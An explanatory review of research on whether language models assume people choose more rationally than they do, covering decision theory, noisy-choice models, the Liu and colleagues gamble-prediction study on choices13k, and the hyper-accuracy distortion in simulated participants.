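# Evidence that language models assume people act more rationally than they do

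## Rational choice, noisy choice and inference from choices

Large language models, which chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on, learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Researchers and companies also use them to predict what people will choose, to stand in for participants in surveys and experiments, and to infer what people want from what they do. These uses all depend on assumptions about how people decide, and those assumptions can be wrong in a consistent direction. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared five models with a large record of people's choices between gambles. When the models reasoned in writing first, they predicted that people would pick the option with the best average payoff far more reliably than people do. A small gamble can illustrate most of the decision theory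 needed to interpret this result.

### Expected value and expected utility

Suppose a person can choose between $4 for certain and a gamble that pays $10 half of the time and nothing otherwise. The expected value of an option is its average payoff, calculated by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results. The sure option has an expected value of $4, and the gamble has an expected value of 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $0 = $5. Someone who wants the highest average payoff takes the gamble, which Liu and colleagues count as the rational choice.

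Philosophers and economists usually defend a looser benchmark. In expected utility theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines it, one weights the utility of each outcome, a number for how much the person values it, and not the sum of money:

EU(A) = Σ P(outcome, given A) × U(outcome)

Utility need not rise in proportion to money. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a further coin is worth less to someone who already has many, so a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 while a pauper may sensibly refuse. If utility is the square root of the payoff, the sure $4 has a utility of 2 and the gamble an expected utility of about 1.58, so the rational choice is the $4. A person who takes the $4 therefore fails to maximize expected value but may still be choosing rationally. The utility function must be strongly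 curved to produce this result for a few dollars, which limits how far this explanation can be relied on. Even expected utility is disputed as a account of rationality: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists aversion to risk among four standing challenges to the claim that it covers all rational preferences.

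### How people depart from it

Whatever its standing as advice, expected utility does poorly as a description of behaviour. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, described a certainty effect: people give too little weight to outcomes that are merely probable when the alternative is certain. That favours the $4. In later work, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and a series of sure amounts, and calculated from the choices what sum of cash each gamble was worth to each student. The medians for a $100 stake show the pattern:

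| Gamble | Expected value | Median cash value | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win $100 | $5 | $14 | seeks it |
| 95% chance to win $100 | $95 | $78 | avoids it |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$8 | avoids it |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$84 | seeks it |

Psychologists call this the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes, and 22 of the 25 students showed all four parts of it. People buy lottery tickets, buy insurance, turn down good bets in favour of a sure gain, and gamble to escape a nearly sure loss.

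Prospect theory, the two psychologists' account of the pattern, changes expected utility in two places. People value gains and losses from where they stand now, and losses weigh more heavily; and they respond to a distorted version of each probability. With the median figures from the 1992 experiment, a gain of x has the value x^0.88, a loss of the same size has the value −2.25 × x^0.88, and a probability p of a gain carries the weight

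w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61 (0.69 for losses).

This curve lies above the true probability for small chances and below it for moderate and large ones. In the example, the 50% chance gets a weight of only about 0.42. Since 10^0.88 is about 7.59, the gamble has a value of about 0.42 × 7.59 = 3.19, while the sure $4 has a value of about 3.39. A person with these median figures therefore takes the $4, and would prefer any sure amount above about $3.74 to the gamble.

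The same students were also inconsistent. When Tversky and Kahneman repeated six of the gambles in another session, the correlation between a gamble's two sets of cash values averaged only 0.55. People's choices are therefore biased in a predictable direction and also vary around that bias, and a model can get either one wrong without the other.

### Noisily rational choice

The wobble is the easier part to put into a formula. In noisily rational choice, or Boltzmann choice, better options are more likely but never certain:

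P(option) = exp(β × U(option)) / Σ exp(β × U(each option))

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. The choice is random at β = 0 and approaches perfect as β grows. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) use this choice rule in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* as a common model for many kinds of human behaviour that a robot might learn from, such as giving demonstrations or pressing the off switch.

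With two options, the choice probabilities depend only on β and the difference in utility between the options. If utility is simply money, the difference in the running example is 5 − 4 = 1, and the probability of taking the gamble is 1 / (1 + exp(−β)), which is about 62% at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. Doubling all the payoffs doubles the difference, so the person with β = 1 now picks the gamble 88% of the time. Mistakes therefore become rarer as they cost more. The value of β also depends on the unit of utility. If the same money is counted in cents, β = 1 becomes β = 0.01, so one should be careful when comparing values of β from different studies.

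Jeon and colleagues derive the rule as the description that assumes the least about someone who settles for a nearly optimal choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that the rule is convenient but notes that other models of noisy choice are just as plausible, such as one in which random disturbances change the options' utilities and the person then reliably picks the best option. The rule descends from work by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce on choices among distinct alternatives, and *LESS is More* (2020) argues that it predicts choices poorly when options are similar. For example, if a second button is added that starts the same gamble, the predicted share of people who take the $4 falls from 27% to 16% at β = 1, even though the second button offers nothing new.

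The most important limitation here is that the formula cannot represent a tendency to choose the option with lower utility. With money as utility, no β of zero or more can put the probability of choosing the gamble below 50%. If most people take the $4, the closest the formula can get is β = 0, which describes them as choosing at random. This is a case of misspecification, meaning that no setting of the model can match how people choose. Researchers disagree about how much harm it does. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that a noisy model with a fitted β approximates many systematic biases well enough to improve inferences about what people want. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that a model which cannot explain behaviour when the goal is known cannot recover an unknown goal from behaviour. Both may be right up to a point.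 A low fitted β stops an observer from reading too much into a biased choice, but it does not show the direction of the bias.

### From a choice back to a goal

A forward model, in the usage of Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, goes from a person's goals, beliefs and situation to a prediction of what the person will do. The Boltzmann formula with utilities filled in is one, and replacing its probabilities with prospect theory's weights gives another. An inverse model runs the other way, from the action to the goals behind it. The link between them is Bayes' rule, which for a goal g and an observed action a reads

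P(g | a) = P(a | g) × P(g) / Σ P(a | g′) × P(g′)

where the sum runs over every candidate goal g′. P(g) is the observer's belief before seeing anything. P(a | g), the likelihood, is the probability of the action if the person had that goal, and it comes straight out of the forward model.

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a person cares only about the average payoff or that they dislike risk so much that the gamble is worth just $3 to them. The person takes the $4. At β = 1, someone who cares only about the average would make that choice 27% of the time, and the cautious person would make it 73% of the time, so the observer's belief that the person is cautious rises from 50% to 73%. A second identical choice raises it to 88%. With a higher β, the same choices would shift the belief more, so an observer who assumes the wrong β will draw too strong or too weak a conclusion from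 them.

A language model can supply the likelihood in several ways. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) studied people searching a simulated flat for household objects. They described the situation and a candidate goal to a model and read off the probability it gave to the observed action. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) asks the model for the probabilities directly. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) has the model generate likely actions for each goal and compares them with what the person did.

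Either way, the language model is now the forward model. If it gives the ideal action more probability than people's behaviour warrants, it models people as too rational, and this error carries over to the goal inferred with Bayes' rule.

### Four measurements

An experimenter who shows a language model the $4 and the gamble can record four different things. The first is the model's own choice, when it is asked which option it takes. The second is its choice when it is told to answer as a particular person, such as a retired teacher who hates risk. The third is its prediction of which option a person will take, or how many of a hundred people will take each one. The fourth is its inference from a choice to a preference, when it is told that somebody took the $4 and asked what that person prefers.

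Papers do not always separate simulating a person's choice from measuring the model's own. Liu and colleagues describe one of their tasks as simulating participants, but in the basic prompt they only ask "Which machine do you choose?" and do not describe a person for the model to play. With that prompt, the task comes close to measuring the model's own choice.

A model's own choices are weak evidence of how it predicts or interprets other people's choices. A chess master can find the best move without expecting a beginner to find it. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models play a game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100 and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Perfectly rational players who expect the same of each other all name 0. Twenty-one of the models guessed lower when the prompt described the opponents as other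 AI models than when it described them as humans. Across those 21, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AI models, though only twelve of them had a median of exactly 0 against AI models. Kim interprets this as self-awareness, but the data can be explained without it. They do show that a model can give the perfectly rational answer without predicting that people will give it. Humans also predict choices that differ from their own. According to Liu and colleagues, David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich found in 2006 that people expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than they themselves are.

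When a model plays a person, its choices depend heavily on how that person is described. In a simulated race to develop AI, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that moving the persona in the prompt from the lowest to the highest appetite for risk raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Choices that change this much with one instruction are weak evidence of any stable preference of the model's own. Models also don't reliably play people the way they predict people will act. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked three models how much money people with different traits would send to a stranger in a trust game, and then had the models play those people. The typical correlation between the predicted and played rankings was 0.83 for the most consistent model and zero for the least.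 These were fairly small models from 2024, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

The model's own choice may still be relevant. The same network produces all four answers, so a tendency to calculate expected values could easily show up in each of them, but this has to be tested.

Results also depend on the form of the prompt. In zero-shot prompting, the experimenter asks for an answer immediately, without worked examples. Liu and colleagues' zero-shot prompts also forbid any explanation. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasons in writing before it answers, so in a question about gambles it can first calculate both expected values. The two methods can give very different results for the same model and question, so a finding about what a model expects of people always describes the model under a particular kind of prompt.

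### Three ways to be too ideal

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models human planning with separate settings for false beliefs, random noise and a systematic bias. A forward model can make people too rational by underestimating any of the three.

An observer can also assume that people know more than they do. Someone who misreads the odds and thinks the $10 gamble wins only 30% of the time values it at $3, so it is sensible for them to take the $4 instead. An observer who assumes this person knew the true odds will wrongly conclude that they dislike risk.

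If β is set too high, the forward model allows for too little error. A person who knows the odds and wants the money may still choose wrongly because they are tired or don't bother to do the sum. A model that leaves out such slips treats every choice as deliberate.

The remaining mistake is to leave out systematic bias, such as favouring the $4 because it is certain. In Evans and colleagues' example of impatience, a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, and will switch to the $100 when the thirtieth day comes. Random slips tend to cancel out over many choices but a bias does not, so an observer who allows only for noise would conclude that a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit wants to smoke.

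These properties do not have to occur together. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) compared people's bets on coloured boxes with those of several language models. DeepSeek and one of OpenAI's models chose more consistently than people did, with almost no randomness. Yet all the models distorted the probabilities more than people did. They treated likely events as even more likely and unlikely events as even less likely, whereas people tend to overweight small chances. These were the models' own choices, but the same combination could occur in a model's predictions of people. A forward model with too little randomness and the wrong bias would make confident but wrong predictions, and a single score for agreement with expected value would not show whether the randomness or the bias was at fault.

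## Predicting which gamble people will choose

The sure $4 and the $10 gamble make up one choice problem. Liu and colleagues gave language models 9,831 such problems and compared the answers with what people had chosen. Their study is the most direct evidence that language models predict people to be more rational than they are. The main numbers need some explanation because some describe which option most people preferred and others describe how large the majority was.

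### The record of human choices

The problems come from a data set called choices13k. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected these choices because earlier data sets had too few problems to distinguish between theories of choice. Influential papers had relied on a few dozen problems, and the largest previous collection had fewer than 300. The researchers showed online workers pairs of gambles and paid them according to one randomly selected choice each. At least 15 people faced each problem, and each of them answered it five times. The data set gives the share of answers that went to each option, which might be 62% for A and 38% for B.

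The full collection has 13,006 problems. Liu and colleagues dropped problems with hidden probabilities and those without feedback, in which participants chose again without learning what the gambles had paid.

### Five models and three tasks

Each prompt described two gambling machines by their payoffs and probabilities. In one task, the model predicted which machine a single person would choose. In another, it predicted the percentage of participants who would choose each machine. In the third, the prompt addressed the model as "you" and the model chose a machine, which comes close to measuring its own choice. Every task had zero-shot and chain-of-thought versions.

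The five models, all from the first half of 2024, are Meta's Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o. Because of the cost, Claude was tested only on the single-person task, and the results include no zero-shot figures for it.

The number of times each model answered a problem matters because a single answer amounts to a prediction that either everyone or no one will choose a given machine. In the zero-shot version of the single-person task, the two Llama models and GPT-4-Turbo answered each problem 15 to 33 times, once for every participant, and the share of answers for each machine served as the prediction. GPT-4o answered only once. With chain of thought, each model answered each problem once, because repeated answers to the same problem never differed in a trial on 1,000 problems.

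### The main result

These are the correlations for the single-person task, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. "Expected value" here means the option with the higher expected value.

| Model | Zero-shot, with people's choices | Zero-shot, with expected value | Chain of thought, with people's choices | Chain of thought, with expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
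| Llama-3-70B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | – | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

People's choices have a correlation of 0.48 with expected value. After reasoning in writing, all five models made predictions with a higher correlation, and GPT-4o's was nearly the maximum. GPT-4o's predictions followed expected value much more closely than they followed people's choices. The pattern was almost the same when GPT-4o chose for itself, with correlations of 0.93 with expected value and 0.61 with people's choices.

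The stronger models generally overestimated people's rationality more. Joshua Peterson, who worked on both the data set and the language-model study, concluded in Boston University's *CDS Assistant Professor Joshua Peterson Merges AI and Behavioral Science* that newer and better models may not solve the problem, since the larger models that reasoned more explicitly predicted even more rational choices. However, five models from a few months of 2024 are limited evidence of a trend.

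In the zero-shot results, by contrast, every model agreed more with people than with expected value, so the claim that models overestimate people's rationality depends on the chain-of-thought results. Chain-of-thought prompting also did not improve the predictions on every measure. For GPT-4-Turbo, it slightly raised the correlation with people but also raised the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted and actual shares, from 0.14 to 0.16. For Llama-3-8B, the error rose from 0.13 to 0.20. Part of the reason is that these models gave many answers per problem in the zero-shot condition but only one with chain-of-thought, which turned graded predictions into all-or-nothing ones.

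### What the zero-shot answers followed

Liu and colleagues looked for a pattern in GPT-4-Turbo's zero-shot predictions by fitting 18 models of choice from psychology and economics to them. Some models were rules of thumb, such as avoiding the gamble with the worst possible outcome. Some accounted for regret or disappointment, and others weighted subjective values by probabilities, as expected utility and prospect theory do.

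Expected value fitted GPT-4-Turbo's predictions rather badly, with an error of 0.161. Expected utility reduced the error to 0.114, which suggests that the predictions reflected each extra dollar being worth a little less than the last. Prospect theory hardly improved on that. Its fitted probability curve was almost straight, so the predictions showed little sign of the distorted probabilities that explain why people buy lottery tickets.

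A model that Peterson and colleagues had developed for the human data fit best, with an error of 0.098. It mixes two utility curves and two probability curves in proportions that depend on the problem. When the model is fitted to people, one probability curve is usually straight and the other is S-shaped. When it was fitted to GPT-4-Turbo, one was straight and the other was nearly flat. A flat curve treats all outcomes as equally likely, so a 5% chance of $100 is worth as much as a 50% chance.

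Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the model often expected people to be rational and in other cases ignored the probabilities completely. A simpler explanation is that a model may fail to combine four or more numbers when it has to answer immediately. That failure would be evidence about the model's arithmetic, not about its view of people.

### Did the models just name the majority choice?

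The chain-of-thought result should be judged by which option GPT-4o named. The fact that it named the same option on every attempt proves nothing about how rational it assumes people are. A forecaster who knows that 60% of people take the $4, and who must give a single answer for what "a person" will choose, does best to answer $4 every time. The forecaster would look completely certain despite knowing that 40% of people choose otherwise.

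Liu and colleagues report a mean squared error, measured against the option with the higher expected value, of 0.028 for GPT-4o and 0.258 for people. When two variables can only be 0 or 1, their squared difference is 1 where they disagree and 0 where they agree, so the mean squared error is the share of disagreements. GPT-4o therefore picked the higher-value option in about 97% of the problems.

The same reading works for people only if the researchers first replaced each problem's percentages with the majority's choice. The paper doesn't mention this step, but its reported figures strongly suggest it. For two evenly balanced yes/no variables, the correlation equals 1 minus twice the error, and 1 − 2 × 0.258 is 0.484, almost exactly the reported 0.4835. The paper's two correlation measures, one based on values and one on ranks, also agree to four decimal places, which would be very unlikely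 with graded percentages. On this reading, the majority of people chose the higher-value option in about 74% of problems.

This answers most of the objection. A forecaster who always named the majority choice would have picked the lower-value option in about 26% of problems, but GPT-4o picked it in only 3%. These figures imply that GPT-4o named the majority choice in between 71% and 77% of problems. In at least nine out of ten of its mistakes, it named the higher-value option when most people chose the lower-value one.

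Peterson and colleagues found that quite simple models could predict the majority choice on many of those 26% of problems, so they were not all unpredictable near-ties. On problems held back from the fitting, a version of expected utility with a fitted utility curve predicted the majority choice 81% of the time, a similar version of prospect theory 82%, and an unconstrained neural network 85%. These models were fitted to about 9,000 problems from the same data set, so it would be unfair to expect GPT-4o to match them without training. Their accuracy does show that people's departures from expected value follow a pattern.

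The yes/no comparison counts a choice that gives up one cent of expected value the same as one that gives up $10, so neither the 74% nor the 97% measures how much expected value people gave up. Noisily rational people would make the one-cent mistake often and the $10 mistake rarely.

### Asking for percentages

The percentage task avoids the objection, because a model that thinks 60% of people will take the $4 can answer 60%. With chain of thought, GPT-4o's percentages still had a correlation of 0.85 with expected value. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reported figures again match what yes/no data would give. The 0.85 therefore probably reflects only which option GPT-4o predicted most people would choose, which was the one with the higher expected value in about 93% of problems. The correlation would be the same whether GPT-4o had answered 55% or 99%.

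GPT-4o's predicted percentages had a mean squared error of 0.128 against the real ones. Answering 50% to every problem would have given an error of about 0.05, as estimated from the reported errors and correlations. GPT-4o did worse than this, even though its predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real percentages, because they were too extreme.

The same figures suggest that both models predicted near-unanimity where people were divided. If the average percentage for an option was about 50, as shuffling the options should ensure, the standard deviation was about 21 points for people's percentages and about 44 for GPT-4o's. The maximum is 50, which occurs when every answer is 0% or 100%. GPT-4-Turbo's standard deviation works out almost the same as GPT-4o's.

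*Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) tested a psychological model called BEAST on choices13k. BEAST, which psychologists had developed on laboratory data, combines expected value with several kinds of biased mental simulation. Its error was about 0.025, a fifth of GPT-4o's. Neural networks trained on choices13k had an error of about 0.013.

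Some of the figures for this task are unreliable. GPT-4o's zero-shot results for agreement with people are identical to Llama-3-70B's chain-of-thought results in the single-person task, so someone probably pasted in the wrong column. Llama-3-70B's chain-of-thought percentages reportedly correlate at 0.84 with expected value but only 0.10 with people, although the same model's correlation with people was 0.62 in the single-person task. The 0.10 could be correct, but it looks like another error.

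### What the prompt said about the person

All the prompts state that the person chooses "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A model might therefore predict the higher-value option only because the prompt states this goal. This is a serious objection, because Liu and colleagues report no version without the sentence. Other evidence also suggests that such instructions matter, at least for models' own choices. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran a large set of classic economics and psychology experiments on language models and found that telling the models to decide rationally reduced their biases.

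In defence of the prompt, the participants were playing for money, and wanting as many dollars as possible does not make someone good at getting them. A model with an accurate picture of people should predict that they will pursue this goal imperfectly. The sentence may well explain part of the gap, but measuring how much would require testing a version of the prompt without it.

The payment rule can make the machine with the lower expected value the better choice. According to the prompt, the person receives 10% of the chosen machine's payout as a bonus, or $0 if the payout is negative, so losses cost them nothing. Suppose one machine pays $5 for certain and another gives an even chance of winning or losing $20. The first has an expected value of $5 and pays a bonus of 50 cents. The second has an expected value of $0, but its bonus is $2 half of the time and nothing otherwise, which averages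 $1. Someone who wants the most money should choose the second machine, but the study would count this as a departure from rational choice. If the participants played by the same rule, they may have been responding sensibly to their incentives in some of the 26% of problems where the majority went against expected value. GPT-4o's predictions departed from expected value in just 3% of problems, so they seem mostly not to reflect this part of the prompt.

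The prompts also leave out part of what the participants experienced. The study of language models used the choices13k problems with feedback, in which people chose five times and saw results along the way. People may switch machines after a risky one pays nothing, or try both out of curiosity. The models had to predict a single choice from a description that didn't mention the repeated choices or the feedback. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, looked for choices13k problems with neither hidden probabilities nor feedback, and found only 1,039.

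### How noisy the participants were

Some of the gap may come from inattentive participants. Thomas and colleagues compared choices13k, whose participants came from the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, with choices people made in laboratories. They focused on problems in which one gamble dominates the other, meaning that it offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given payoff and a better chance of reaching some. Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose the dominating gamble. In 95% of these problems in the laboratory data, people chose it between 84% and 100% of the time. The corresponding range in choices13k was 62% to 97%.

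The researchers could explain more than half of the difference between the data sets by assuming that 27.6% of the online participants guessed at random and that the others chose less consistently than laboratory participants. In the percentage task, guessing pulls every percentage towards 50. Laboratory participants would therefore have been less evenly divided, and GPT-4o's extreme predictions would have been more accurate.

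Random guessing matters much less for the comparison of majorities. If 70% of attentive people prefer an option and 27.6% of participants guess, the observed share is about 64%, still a majority. Guessing can change the majority when 15 or 20 people are closely split, but it does not systematically turn majorities against expected value. The contrast between 97% and 74% is therefore stronger evidence than the errors in the percentages, and the main doubts about it concern the wording of the prompt and the payment rule.

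### What people would have predicted

Human forecasters might have made the same mistake on these problems, but Liu and colleagues did not collect human predictions, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The closest evidence comes from four studies in *Affect, Empathy, and Regressive Mispredictions of Others' Preferences Under Risk* (Faro and Rottenstreich, 2006), in which people predicted others' risky choices. Participants correctly predicted when others would avoid risk and when they would seek it, but substantially underestimated the strength of both tendencies.

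Someone who is indifferent to risk and makes no mistakes always picks the gamble with the higher expected value, so this error is in the same direction as GPT-4o's. But the forecasters in those studies still expected people to have weaker versions of the usual attitudes to risk, whereas GPT-4o's single-person predictions barely reflected those attitudes.

By contrast, participants in three experiments by Hsee and Weber (1997) predicted that others would be more risk-seeking than themselves, for both gains and losses. This fits with predictions being too close to risk-neutral for gains, where people usually avoid risk, but not for losses, where people often gamble already. The effect disappeared when participants had a vivid individual in mind rather than an abstract one. The language-model prompts describe a very abstract "person", so a fair comparison would need human forecasters who read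 exactly the same description.

### Changing who makes the choice

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o predict the choices of women and men aged 18–35, 45–60 and 65–85. With chain of thought, its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 to 0.97 with expected value and 0.53 to 0.55 with real choices across all six groups, so specifying age and gender evidently made little difference. Because the data set does not record participants' age or gender, it is unknown whether GPT-4o predicted any particular group correctly.

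They then asked GPT-4o to predict a monkey's choices instead of a person's. The correlation between its predictions and expected value fell to 0.87, but the correlation with real human choices rose to 0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 for the six groups. The 0.61 from the main experiment is not the right baseline, because the reported p-values imply that these extra runs used only about 1,000 problems.

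The correlation with human choices rose in the monkey variation, so the monkey's departures from expected value must have tended to fall on problems where people depart from it too. If GPT-4o had made the monkey less rational by switching some answers at random, the correlation would have dropped to about 0.48. GPT-4o could apparently produce some of the human pattern but did not do so when predicting people. The monkey predictions matched people better only when GPT-4o reasoned in writing. In the zero-shot version, they matched slightly worse than the other predictions did.

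Marantz and Plonsky studied 1,000 choices between lotteries described only in words, such as one that is consistent but offers no surprisingly high rewards, so nobody could calculate an expected value. They had an untuned language model answer as a participant and used a regression to rescale its answers to human percentages. On 100 new problems, the rescaled answers had an error of 0.017 and identified the majority choice 87% of the time. The regression had learned from human data, so this is not a clean test of the model's unaided predictions, and the problems differ from those in choices13k. Still, the results also suggest that models overestimate people's rationality most when the prompt supplies numbers to multiply.

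Written reasoning also does not have to end in a calculation of expected value. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trained a small model on choices13k, after which the model's reasoning drew on framing, anchoring and the underweighting of small probabilities.

Liu and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and concluded that it made little difference. The printed temperature results cannot support this. At temperature 0, they give a correlation of 0.54 between GPT-4o's chain-of-thought predictions and expected value, but the main results give 0.94 for the same setting. The 0.54 is almost certainly a copying error, because the first two values in its column are identical to the values for agreement with people. The correlations of 0.96 to 0.97 from the demographic prompts also support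 the higher figure. The entries for higher temperatures are not exact copies, so the effect of raising the temperature is unclear.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a direct rerun of these experiments on newer models. This is a large gap because the models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4o and commonly reason before they answer. Several newer studies are similar, but most measure the models' own choices rather than their predictions of people's choices.

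In January 2026, Bini and colleagues reported a trend opposite to the one from 2024. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people on tasks about preferences, but on tasks about beliefs, the advanced large models often gave rational answers. The prompts may explain some of the disagreement, because the 2024 models were told to maximize dollars even when they chose for themselves, and telling the models in the 2026 study to be rational made them less biased.

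Other results show no simple trend in either direction. In the betting experiment in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), the GPT and Gemini models avoided risk more than people did, while the other models sought risk more than people did. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares reasoning models with conversational ones on risky choices, but its 324 questions per model are built from only three basic pairs of gambles, while choices13k has thousands.

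*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, on choices between cheaper and better versions of everyday products. Like people, all of them chose the better version more often when the prompt presented the purchase as a treat rather than a routine errand. But only about a quarter of the model and prompt combinations showed the changes in sensitivity to both price and quality that a theory of human choice predicts. Neither larger models nor written reasoning reliably produced more human-like behaviour.

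Among the newer studies, *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) is closest to the original question. It compared two models' simulated lottery choices with real respondents' choices. Both models' choices differed more from the real ones when the models worked in Chinese than in English, even though Chinese was closer to the respondents' everyday language.

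## Simulated participants whose answers are too accurate

GPT-4o erred on gambles by predicting too many good choices. Language models that simulate people can also err by giving correct answers that real participants would not know. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) named this error the hyper-accuracy distortion in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, after finding it while testing whether OpenAI's models could stand in for the participants of well-known studies.

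### Turing Experiments

Aher and colleagues devised a test of whether a model could reproduce a whole sample of people, mistakes included. They called it a Turing Experiment, after Alan Turing's imitation game, which tests whether a machine can pass for one person. A program writes a short account of someone taking part in a study and leaves a gap for the person's answer. The model fills the gap, completing the record of one simulated participant. The program repeats this with many other names, and the researchers compare the records with the results of the real study. The participants differ only in their names, each of which combines a title with one of 500 surnames, 100 from each of five racial groups in US census data.

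A model trained on text about a study might repeat the study's results. The training data for OpenAI's models almost certainly included text about all the studies Aher and colleagues used, so they wrote new versions of three of their four experiments. They adjusted the wording of the prompts only to get usable answers, without checking whether the results matched the human ones.

### Ten general-knowledge questions

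In 1907, Francis Galton published an analysis of 787 guesses of the weight of an ox. The guesses varied widely, but their median was within nine pounds of the true weight. To simulate this "wisdom of crowds", Aher and colleagues took five general-knowledge questions that 52 people had answered in a 2013 study and wrote five more, including how many keys a piano has. The prompt explained that the participant, such as Ms. Huang, could not look anything up and should guess if unsure. The researchers put each question to 1,500 simulated people.

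The table shows the results for two of the older questions, on the melting point of aluminium in degrees Celsius and the length of a year on Mars in Earth days. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers, so a range of zero means at least half of the participants gave the same number.

| Who answered | Aluminium, median | Aluminium, interquartile range | Mars, median | Mars, interquartile range |
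|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 240 | 532 | 365 | 376 |
| davinci | 435 | 887 | 327 | 658 |
| text-davinci-002 | 660 | 0 | 366 | 322 |
| text-davinci-003 | 660 | 0 | 687 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 660 | 0 | 687 | 0 |
| Correct answer | 660 | – | 687 | – |

The typical real person apparently guessed that a year on Mars is as long as one on Earth. Text-davinci-003 (LM-6 in the paper), which OpenAI released in late 2022, had a median answer that was exactly right and an interquartile range of zero on all ten questions. ChatGPT did the same, while GPT-4 was slightly less exact, mostly because it rounded the speed of light.

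When asked how many chromosomes a dog has, at least half of the participants simulated by text-davinci-002 answered 38, which is the number for a cat. The correct answer is 78. The model seems to have given most of its participants its own answer, whether or not it was correct. If so, the models failed to vary what people know, rather than assuming that people know everything, and the simulated answers became more accurate as the models' own knowledge improved.

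### Does alignment training cause it?

Aher and colleagues suspected that the distortion came from alignment training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and answer truthfully. A model rewarded for true answers may give them even when it is speaking for someone who would not know them. To test this, they compared davinci, a base model without this training, with three successors that presumably had increasing amounts of it. The distortion grew from each model to the next, consistent with their suspicion.

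This is weak evidence because OpenAI had not published how the models differed, and the later models may also have known more. Davinci did not simulate people faithfully either, since its answers varied more than people's on three of the five questions with human data.

A better test would start from a single base model, apply only the alignment training, and repeat the ten questions at several points during it. It would also ask the base model the questions directly. If the base model does not know the melting point of aluminium, its scattered answers come from its own ignorance and are not evidence of how it models Ms. Huang. If it does know, and still has Ms. Huang guess wrong, then alignment training has probably damaged an ability to hold knowledge back.

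### Human behaviour that the models reproduced

The same paper contains evidence that over-accuracy about facts does not imply over-rationality about money. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who only wants money should therefore accept any offer above zero, but people typically reject unfair ones. (A person who cares about fairness may be rational to do so, so the benchmark here is income and not utility.)

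Aher and colleagues ran the game with 10,000 pairs of names and every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10. Text-davinci-002, the largest model they tested on it, came close to the human pattern. Its simulated players almost always accepted half or more of the money and rarely accepted $0 or $1. The four smaller models barely responded to the size of the offer. Two nearly always accepted and one nearly always rejected.

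Text-davinci-002 had also given the exact answer, with an interquartile range of zero, to six of the ten general-knowledge questions. The same model was therefore over-accurate about most of the facts but still rejected unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game. The comparison would be stronger if the researchers had also run the game on text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which show the worst distortion, but those models came out too late to be included. The Ultimatum Game is also the only experiment for which the researchers wrote no new version, so the model may have been following published descriptions of how people play.

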